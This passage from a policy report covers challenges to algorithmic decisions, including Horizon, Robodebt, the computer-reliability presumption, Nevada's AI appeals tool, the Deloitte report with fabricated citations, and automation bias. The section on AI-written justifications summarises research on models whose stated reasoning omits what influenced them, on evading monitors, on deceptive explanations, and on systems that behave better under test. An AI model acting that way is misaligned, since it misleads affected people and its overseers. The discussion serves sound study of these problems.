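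The coding also has problems. Stewart did it alone, and recoding 50 cases two weeks later gave the same answer on access in 47 of them, which shows only that one person was consistent. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system and no access if they could not. People who cannot say what is wrong with a system tend to lose, so this rule builds some of the result into the data. Loomis counts as having had no access, although he had seen both his scores and the answers they were based on.

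The paper's list of cases does not match its totals either. It shows 14 resolved cases without access, of which claimants won one. Part of the reason is that three lawsuits appear in the text as losses despite access, but in the list as cases without it. Three other losses, all against Uber or Lyft, depended on contracts that sent disputes to private arbitration, so evidence about the algorithm may not have mattered. At least one entry looks wrong. Stewart counts *People v. Wakefield* as a case in which the defence won access to the source code of DNA software, but New York's highest court ruled in 2022, in a case of that name, that the defendant was not entitled to the code.

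So the percentages deserve little weight, though reversing the pattern would take a great many such errors. The list also includes Robodebt and both 2019 Horizon judgments as wins with full access. That is correct by the study's rules, but the subpostmasters got access nearly 20 years after they first complained, and the study does not measure how many people suffer while a claimant is still trying to see the files.

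Stewart's comparison of access and explanation is more interesting. Four claimants without access received a detailed explanation of the decision, and all four lost. Among claimants with access, those who received a detailed explanation won about as often as those who received none. Four cases prove very little, but the finding makes sense. A woman who learns that an algorithm refused her a loan because of her "high debt-to-income ratio" still cannot tell whether the lender added up her debts correctly or approved other people with the same ratio.

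Stewart concludes that a claimant has to pass two gates. The procedural gate is whether she can get the evidence, and the doctrinal gate is whether the law allows her claim even if the evidence supports it. Stewart's examples of the doctrinal gate, six lawsuits against online platforms, are poor ones. According to Stewart, the claimants had full access to evidence about the algorithms and lost because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. But courts rejected the two best-known cases, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, before the companies had to disclose anything, and in *Taamneh* the Supreme Court relied on anti-terrorism law and did not rule on Section 230. The distinction is still sound. Robodebt's victims could pass the procedural gate with a payslip and a calculator, but tribunal members who disagreed with Carney about the law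 still accepted averaging.

### A right to test the system

To help people overcome the procedural barrier, Stewart proposes a legal right to run changed-input tests. Anyone rejected partly because of an algorithm could ask, within 30 days, to submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see the scores. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 with an employer whose pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She would not win automatically, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

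This would break the circle described earlier, because she could look for a fault before having to tell a judge what it was. She would not need the source code, so the supplier could keep its trade secrets. The employer would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour her, which would give companies a good reason to keep old versions.

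The proposal is weaker for the systems this report is mostly about. Stewart would not let people test fraud detectors directly, in case fraudsters used the tests to learn how to avoid detection. Licensed representatives would run the tests for them instead. Many of the systems governments use to check benefit claims would presumably fall under that exception. Companies might also program a model to behave better when it was being tested, as some carmakers did with emissions, so regulators would have to run tests without warning. Each person would also be testing only her own case, so Stewart suggests that people pool their results. This would help greatly with systemic errors, since it could show strangers that they all had the same problem.

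### The presumption that the computer was right

Courts in England and Wales also presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, which makes it harder for people to challenge accusations based on computer records.

Until 2000 the rule was closer to the opposite. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a computer-produced document as evidence only if it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault could not have affected the document. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that misuse of the computer had made the document inaccurate.

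In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted prosecuting organisations about replacing this rule with a presumption that computers work. Computer Weekly reported that the Post Office's criminal law division, one of those consulted, called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and supported the change. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption replaced it the following year, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

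On paper, the presumption that software was working correctly is easy to overcome. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) says that if the defence can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was. But a subpostmaster could usually show that only with records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, and the Post Office was both the supposed victim and the prosecutor. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The judge let the case go ahead without it, the jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive", especially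 in private prosecutions like the Post Office's.

The old rule may not have saved her. In 1993 the House of Lords decided that a shop's store detective could satisfy section 69 by testifying that the tills had been working. Fujitsu's employees were willing to vouch for Horizon in much the same way. They kept putting similar assurances in their witness statements after the repeal, and at the 2019 trial one of them accepted that this was standard company wording. Section 69 would have given defence lawyers somebody to cross-examine, but they would still have needed the error logs to do it well. One alternative proposal would therefore leave the presumption alone and make it a crime to withhold evidence collected for a prosecution.

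### Attempts at reform

In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The consultation closed that April, and by September 2026 the government had not published a response.

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords that the Victims and Courts Bill bring back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew the amendment and returned in March with a milder one, which she also withdrew. It would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the minister believing that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. He was willing to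 give her the benefit of the doubt, but pointed out that a change to those rules would leave the presumption in place, and asked what would happen in the civil courts, as Parallel Parliament records. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

Ministers from both main parties have resisted changing the presumption for much the same reason. Baroness Kidron quoted Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, as saying that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, and that changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors (Parallel Parliament). This is a fair objection to bringing back section 69 unchanged, because prosecutors might have to certify every text message, but it is weaker against a narrower rule. The government's consultation suggested covering evidence generated by software, including AI, and excluding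 material that a device merely records, such as photographs, messages and breathalyser readings. According to Arbuthnot's summary of a letter from the minister, also in Parallel Parliament, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot observed that criminal courts in both countries continue to function.

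### What the presumption would mean for AI

The presumption makes even less sense for AI, because a model can be working exactly as intended and still be wrong about the defendant.

Suppose a hypothetical fraud detector catches 90% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. If 1% of 10,000 claimants are fraudsters, it will flag 90 of the 100 fraudsters and 495 of the 9,900 honest claimants. About 85% of the people it flags are innocent, even though it hasn't malfunctioned. A court would be right to presume that the detector was working correctly, but on the flag alone, the defendant would still probably be innocent.

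It would be more useful to make whoever relies on the output show how often the system is wrong in similar cases. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who responded to the government's call for evidence, want to put the burden of proof on the prosecution and its expert witnesses, and to scrutinise more complex and less transparent technologies more closely. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts evidence rules for American federal courts, has been considering something similar. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) identifies a gap that can let in machine output without the reliability test it would have to pass if a human expert gave the same evidence. The proposed Rule 707 would apply that test to the machine's output. The committee reviewed the proposal again in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

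### Rights to an explanation

European law does more to help the person affected. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had a right to know, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The court also held that Austria could not exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a rule.

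This is an improvement because the supplier no longer decides for itself what is secret. It falls short of Stewart's testing right because the firm still chooses which differences in her data to describe. The ruling does not bind British courts.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits count as high-risk. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article gives no right to the evidence behind that explanation. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, so it is doubtful how much use people can make of it before then.

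Australia has a more modest new duty. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires government agencies and many businesses to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies where a computer program makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must describe the kinds of decision and the kinds of personal information involved. Under this rule, a Robodebt recipient might have learned that a program was using tax records to raise debts, but the department would not have had to disclose that the program averaged income.

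### The suppliers' case, and some compromises

Suppliers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A company that has spent years on a program doesn't want to reveal it to a claimant's expert who works for a competitor. Detailed knowledge of a fraud detector helps fraudsters, and a model's training data may contain other people's private records. These are good reasons to protect code, a model's internal numbers and raw data, but much less convincing reasons to withhold an error rate or the record of what the system did with the claimant's own file.

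Courts often handle this problem with a protective order, which lets the other side's experts examine confidential material if they agree not to share it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered that the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, be disclosed under a protective order. The program had about 170,000 lines, and its co-creator had argued that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to review them all. That argument is weaker now, because an AI model can go through 170,000 lines very quickly, provided the order lets the expert use one.

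Access under a protective order may still be insufficient. In Houston, the teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the ratings. The order may also prevent an expert who does find a fault from telling anyone outside the case. That matters little if the fault affected one person, but if the error is systemic, the next claimant has to start from nothing.

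An agency can avoid much of this by settling the terms before it signs, when its bargaining power is greatest. The contract can require the supplier to keep old versions and logs, allow outside testing, disclose what a court or claimant needs, and impose the same terms on its subcontractors. But an agency that would rather not know about faults has little reason to ask for these terms.

AI is making it harder for suppliers to keep their source code secret. They normally deliver software as machine code, which a computer can run but people can barely read, and rebuilding the source code from it is very slow work for a person. An AI can now help by proposing readable source code, which a computer can check by compiling it and comparing the result with the original program. An expert with a copy of an accounting program might therefore be able to look for bugs without the supplier's help, though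 many licences forbid this. She would still need the institution's logs to show that a bug had affected a particular branch.

This doesn't work for a model that runs on the supplier's servers, because neither the claimant nor the agency receives a copy. At most they could rebuild the program that sends questions to the model. To test the model itself, they need the supplier's cooperation, a contract that guarantees it, or a court order.

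## Do fluent AI-written justifications make wrong outputs easier to defend?

Fluent AI-written justifications probably make a wrong output easier to defend to someone who has only a letter and no way to check it. They help much less when the institution has to publish them and an expert reads them. European law gives some people a right to an explanation, and an institution that owes thousands of explanations can now have a language model write them. Many will be after-the-fact explanations, which are reasons written for an output that already exists and may not describe how it came about.

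The worry about these explanations depends on four claims:

1. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any output at almost no cost.
2. The reason need not describe how the output arose.
3. Readers take fluent writing as a sign that the output is right.
4. The institution can therefore answer complaints and close them without examining the fault.

The first claim needs little argument. Robodebt raised hundreds of thousands of debts, and paying officials to write a reasoned letter about each one would have been very expensive. A language model could write them for a few cents each, and could write as fluently about the false debts as about the real ones. Researchers have tested the second and third claims in some detail, but the fourth hardly at all.

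### Stated reasons and real ones

Misleading explanations were possible before language models could write them. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named the practice of publishing simple rules that look fair and seem to explain an unfair model. They wrote a program to search for such rules and tried it on data about income and reoffending. It found short lists of rules that matched most of an unfair model's outputs but looked considerably fairer than the model was.

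An explanation can match most of a model's decisions and still hide the wrongful ones. Suppose a model decides 10,000 benefit claims by income, but refuses 300 people whose incomes qualify them because they have foreign surnames. The agency explains that the model decides by income. That explanation matches 97% of the decisions, so an auditor who measures only how well it fits would rate it highly and could miss the 300 wrongful refusals that the audit should find.

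A language model can produce explanations like this without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers. For example, they showed a model several worked questions in which the right answer was always option A. The model then tended to choose A on the next question even when A was wrong, and to justify it with reasons based on the question's content. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed a bias like this, and only one mentioned the bias.

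Newer "reasoning" models write out their working before they answer, but that working can still omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a version of the changed-input test. They asked models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so an accurate account of its reasoning would have mentioned it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The working was longer, on average, when it left the hint out.

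Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. The answers can't both be yes, but models sometimes wrote a plausible case for yes each time. The small model GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in this way on 13% of pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04%. But the same Claude model left out three-quarters of the hints, so a model can evidently be consistent and still give incomplete explanations.

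Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a further reason for optimism in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but when a task is so hard that the model needs to write out its working, it has much more trouble keeping the important steps out of the text. If that holds for official decisions, the working should be a fair guide to how a model added up 26 fortnights of earnings, but a poorer guide to whether a surname had changed the outcome of a close decision, because a surname can have that effect without any working.

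These percentages come from models that have since been replaced, and newer ones may do better. But a claimant rarely sees a model's reasoning, only a letter. If one program scores her claim and a language model then writes the letter, the language model has her file and the result but may have no information about how the score was produced. Without that information it can only guess at the reasons, and a better model will make a more plausible guess. Making models more honest about their own reasoning would not fix this, because a different program produced the score.

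### Do reasons make people accept wrong answers?

Danry and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They collected 23,840 judgments from 1,192 people about whether statements such as news headlines were true. An AI system told participants whether each statement was true or false, sometimes wrongly, and sometimes added an explanation. Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with deceptive explanations. Surprisingly, deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

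Participants did find an explanation less credible when its conclusion did not follow from its reasons. Trusting AI less or being more inclined to reflect did not reliably protect people from being misled. The experiment is only a rough guide to official letters, because the researchers deliberately produced misleading explanations and people know more about their own earnings than about a headline.

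In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes by having 308 people answer difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers if the model also gave sources. They also relied less on them if the explanation contradicted itself, so an explanation with a visible flaw did help some readers catch an error.

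Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), also found that people were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, even if the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Unfortunately, Chen found that a model's working was longer when it left out what had influenced it, so explanations with such omissions may inspire more confidence.

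*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, is the largest study of AI persuasion. Almost 77,000 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue, and the researchers checked about 467,000 of the models' factual claims. The most persuasive models packed their replies with information. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

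That doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people. The researchers got the effect partly by training models on what had persuaded people before, and an agency could do something similar without meaning any harm. If it tried several ways of writing refusal letters and kept the one that led to the fewest appeals, it would be selecting for persuasion, though it might think the letters had just become clearer.

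The third claim therefore seems broadly right for readers who can't check the answer themselves. The experiments provide less evidence about readers who can check it, such as a claimant with all her payslips.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada has gone further than most governments in using AI to draft decisions with legal force. People refused unemployment benefits there can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation bought a tool from Google to draft those rulings. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the tool compares the transcript of the Zoom hearing with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision, which the referee verifies. The tool draws on a database of Nevada's unemployment law and previous appeals,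 according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

The plan puts AI into the procedure that people use to correct mistakes. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the state would start using the tool within weeks, at a total cost of $2.6 million. Under the contract, the tool's rulings had to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. A tool that only just met that standard would draft 100 wrong rulings in every 1,000, each with reasons attached. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law and failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both problems had been fixed, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected.

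The department's own publicity gave a different impression. In its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR called its early results "nothing short of transformational" and reported that decisions took up to 75% less time. Those results can have come from nothing more than trials. The entry also cites validation by the Department of Justice as objective proof of better performance, although the Department of Labor sets the federal standards for unemployment appeals.

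By September 2026 the department had begun using AI in the appeals process, according to News From The States. Claimants do not have to consent. Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reported that a committee of state legislators had approved a request for a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions, which the legislature will take up in the session beginning on 1 February 2027.

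The tool drafts a ruling in about five minutes, and the referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Whether referees catch wrong drafts in that time depends partly on how people check machines. But the reasons in a ruling also matter after the referee signs it. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the law professor Frank Pasquale relays a warning that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a claimant may be unable to get a wrong ruling overturned in court. American courts tend to defer to agencies on disputed facts and which witnesses to believe.

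If a woman told the hearing "I didn't quit" and the transcription software recorded "I did quit", the tool would draft a refusal that cited the right law and followed logically from the transcript. A referee who remembered the hearing might notice the error, but a judge who later read the ruling would see nothing wrong with it. Even if she had doubts, she might not be free to reconsider the factual finding.

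### Answering complaints in bulk

Private insurers also use AI to write to customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that AI was drafting nearly all of the roughly 50,000 messages about claims that the American insurer Allstate sent each day. Staff still checked them for accuracy. The company was pleased that the drafts showed more empathy and used less jargon than those its employees wrote. This helps customers who have just suffered a loss, but the decision in the letter can still be wrong.

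A denial letter can be misleading even when no language model wrote it. In The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant who opposes Nevada's tool, points to lawsuits over algorithms that deny medical claims. Doctors in those cases were said to have spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. If a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a case, a letter telling the patient that a doctor reviewed it and found the treatment unnecessary is misleading.

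Nobody seems to have tested the fourth claim, that AI-written replies let institutions close complaints without investigating them. The Post Office did this for years with replies written by people. AI lets institutions write more replies, and complainants can use it to write more complaints. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Guillaud (2026), in *L’IA pour faire des économies dans le secteur public*, borrows The Economist's idea of an AI arms race between the state and its citizens, which the state will not necessarily win.

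A subpostmaster with a language model could have written the Post Office a much better letter in 2001, but she still wouldn't have had Fujitsu's error logs. And an office that receives ten times as many well-written complaints will be tempted to have AI answer them, and then the two sides could exchange many letters without anyone opening the records.

AI-written letters might also make a systemic error harder for its victims to notice. If an agency sends everyone the same form letter, two people who compare letters can see that the same thing happened to both. A language model could give one person a reason about her second job and another a reason about his late paperwork, even though the same faulty calculation produced both debts. Each would then respond to the reason in their own letter. This is speculative, but it would be a natural result of writing each letter around the individual's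 file.

### The Deloitte review

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the software that automatically penalises jobseekers, for example by pausing their payments. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a judge.

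Deloitte explained how this had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. DEWR had agreed to let the firm use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. At the end of the review, Deloitte's team also used AI for two "publishing related tasks". One was shortening a summary of the Amato case, in which the Federal Court had found Robodebt's use of averaging unlawful in 2019. The other was completing and formatting the report's citations. Staff checked what the tools produced and corrected some errors, but missed others.

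DEWR missed them as well. Three days before the date on the report, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, according to another set of emails that DEWR released. Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers. Somebody had evidently checked the footnotes' links, but that check could not catch an invented book cited without a link.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when he read that his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He said he "instantaneously knew" that either AI had invented the book or it was the world's best kept secret, and he then found more problems (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

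On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of citation errors in the report. The report cited two non-existent books by Crawford, one of them on five pages, and a non-existent article by another academic. It also cited an article by Terry Carney, the tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt, under the wrong title, though the journal and issue were real. Deloitte used the article to support a point about designing software in modules, but Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare.

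A second list followed five days later. The report quoted "Justice Davis" in the Amato case as writing that "the burden rests on the decision-maker to be satisfied on the evidence" that a debt is owed. The judge's name is Davies, and the report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that had no such paragraphs. In three places, it gave the case a reference number that belongs to an unrelated migration dispute. The invented sentence is close to what Robodebt's critics had been arguing for years, which probably made people who knew the subject less likely to notice the error.

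Deloitte and DEWR then disagreed about what Deloitte had admitted. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied on 8 September that "at no point" had the firm told her department that generative AI was to blame. She asked Deloitte to correct the record and repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive later reported that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought Deloitte should return the full fee.

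Deloitte's corrected version is dated 26 September. The firm wrote that it had carried out an "independent review" of the document, directed by its own Chief Risk Officer, and that none of the findings or recommendations had changed. The revised report disclosed that Deloitte had used AI to analyse code, the use DEWR had approved. The list of changes Deloitte sent with it included no disclosure of the AI use that had caused the errors.

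DEWR put the new version online on a Friday before a long weekend. The new version deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes and had a rewritten reference list, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). The department called these "a small number of corrections" on its website, in *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025). Rishniw had warned in September that the errors risked undermining the substance of the analysis. In October a spokesperson said that the substance was retained, according to Accounting Times' *Deloitte to refund government after using AI in $440k report* (2025). About a week later, Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

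The department may well have been right about the substance. The review involved interviews and an examination of the code, and it reported real problems, including system defects and rules that were hard to trace back to the legislation, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. But if more than a dozen references could be removed without changing any of the findings, they had never supported those findings and were there to make the report look well supported.

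The case fits the first half of the argument better than the second. AI produced convincing but invented references with almost no effort, and neither the firm nor its client noticed. But the report criticised an automated system, so the references didn't protect the system and instead gave anyone who disliked the findings an excuse to ignore them. Rudge, an outsider, also exposed the errors within seven weeks, far faster than Horizon's were exposed. He could do this because the report was public, it named its sources, and he knew the people it cited. A jobseeker who gets a private letter about a penalty has none of these advantages.

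### What written reasons give away

Officials have invented reasons without AI. Someone at the Australian department behind Robodebt gave the Ombudsman a false account of how the scheme had changed, and the Post Office described a software bug as an issue that was "not a technical one". As Pasquale notes, officials were also rubber-stamping other people's drafts long before automation, and some legal scholars defend the practice when it saves time without making decisions worse. AI makes it easier for an institution to invent reasons, and to do so without anyone deliberately lying.

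Written reasons can also help the person who receives them. A bare demand for A$5,200 gives her no specific claim to dispute. If the letter states that she earned A$1,000 in the fortnight ending 12 March, she can produce a payslip showing that she earned nothing. An institution's errors are easier to expose when it gives specific reasons, which is consistent with Kim's finding that people rely less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. The danger is greater with reasons that sound specific but can't be checked, such as a reference to "inconsistencies in your reported circumstances". An agency that wanted fewer challenges could tell its model to write such reasons.

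AI can also do much of the checking. A program that looked up every work in Deloitte's footnotes would have flagged the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford before publication. The Carney citation is harder to check because the article exists under another title, and a checker would have to read it to discover that it makes a different argument. Current models can do this if they have the text. Staff at both Deloitte and DEWR could also have looked up the references by hand in July 2025.

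Some legal systems limit after-the-fact explanations. Chinese law prohibits public bodies from justifying their administrative decisions afterwards, according to *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (2026). American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, a rule that dates from a 1943 Supreme Court case. These rules would stop an agency from using a language model to write better reasons after someone had sued. But they do little about a tool like Nevada's, which writes the reasons before the decision is final.

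Pasquale wants courts to require officials to do some of the thinking themselves. *Tickner v Chapman* was an Australian case about a development on land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. The law required a minister to consider submissions, but he had relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he had to understand what the submissions said and form his own view. A referee who signed an AI's draft without looking at the evidence would seem to fail that test, though the test does not apply in Nevada and it is hard to prove what an official was thinking. Pasquale also makes a weaker argument, that a language model cannot reason about a case as a clerk would because it merely predicts the next word. Knowing how a system produces its text isn't enough to tell whether the reasoning is good, and people can test the reasoning.

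An older dispute suggests when help with drafting a decision is acceptable. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), the South African lawyer Dario Milo recalls writing the first draft of an arbitrator's award as a trainee in 1999. The losing side was furious when it found out. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the arbitrator could use an assistant. Milo had also been writing up views that the arbitrator already held. Nevada's tool, by contrast, recommends the outcome as well as the reasons, and nobody asks the claimant to agree to its use.

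The law professor Ignacio Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, and that AI can make this harder. His example is the Dutch childcare benefit algorithm that Lord Browne had mentioned in the House of Lords. It gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality, but gave no reasons to the civil servants who reviewed the claims it flagged. The tax authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

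Suppose each flag had come with a fluent explanation from a language model that had read the family's file but knew nothing about how the algorithm scored people. It might have pointed to a missing childcare receipt. The civil servants would have had a reason to put in their letters, and the family would have gone looking for the receipt. On Cofone's view, the authority would still have failed in its duty, because it could not have defended what had actually raised the score. The authority could have tested the explanation by adding the receipt to the file and running the algorithm again; if the score stayed the same, the missing receipt had not raised it.

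## Do staff who check automated outputs catch and overturn errors?

Staff who check automated outputs catch some errors, but they also accept many wrong results that they would probably have avoided by doing the work themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It matters for correction because a checker may be the first person in the institution to notice a fault. The checker's options then depend on whether officials can override the result, meaning replace it with a different one.

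### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving professionals bad advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. These doctors also had more training in questioning AI than most officials will ever get.

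Experience partly protects people from accepting wrong outputs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a rating they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced radiologists and about 45% for the very experienced ones.

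Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect among 28 pathology experts, who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. Wrong AI advice made them abandon a correct first estimate in 7% of cases. Making their own estimate before seeing the AI's probably helped. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested the order directly and found that wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgment. A Nevada referee who has just held a hearing may therefore be better able to reject an AI's draft ruling than an official who sees the AI's answer on opening a file.

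There is also good evidence from real work that checking can succeed. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a glitch made the software show them wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where going against it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told the workers about the glitch, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form a view without the score.

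Having independent evidence is probably the main condition for useful checking, because it lets an official notice when an output doesn't fit that evidence. An official who has only the output and a persuasive explanation has nothing to compare the output with.

### When rejecting a result costs more than accepting it

Workplace rules affect whether checkers act on their doubts. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends next steps to caseworkers, including in cases where someone may be removed from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the training manuals under freedom of information law, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials could accept a recommendation by clicking a button, but to reject one they had to tick boxes and write an explanation. The Home Office describes the tool as rules-based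 and says that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits.

Requiring staff to give reasons when they disagree with an output may help somebody find a fault, but it also makes disagreeing more work than accepting. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag the error. An institution could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

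Targets can make it even harder for staff to overrule an algorithm. The American health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth expected staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, which is about four hours for a predicted stay of 17 days. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was a guide and did not make coverage decisions, but employees with that target had little freedom to depart from its predictions.

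In Rosbach's experiment, time pressure did not make the experts give in to wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. Lack of time may matter more in an office, because officials can choose not to check at all.

From 2014, Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job centre clerks could change the result. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas and colleagues, 2015) reported that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases, and cited lack of time, fear of what supervisors would say and a belief that the process was objective. The same figure would be reassuring if the algorithm had been right 99% of the time, so a low override rate is hard to interpret unless somebody has independently checked a sample of the results.

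### Green's objection to human oversight

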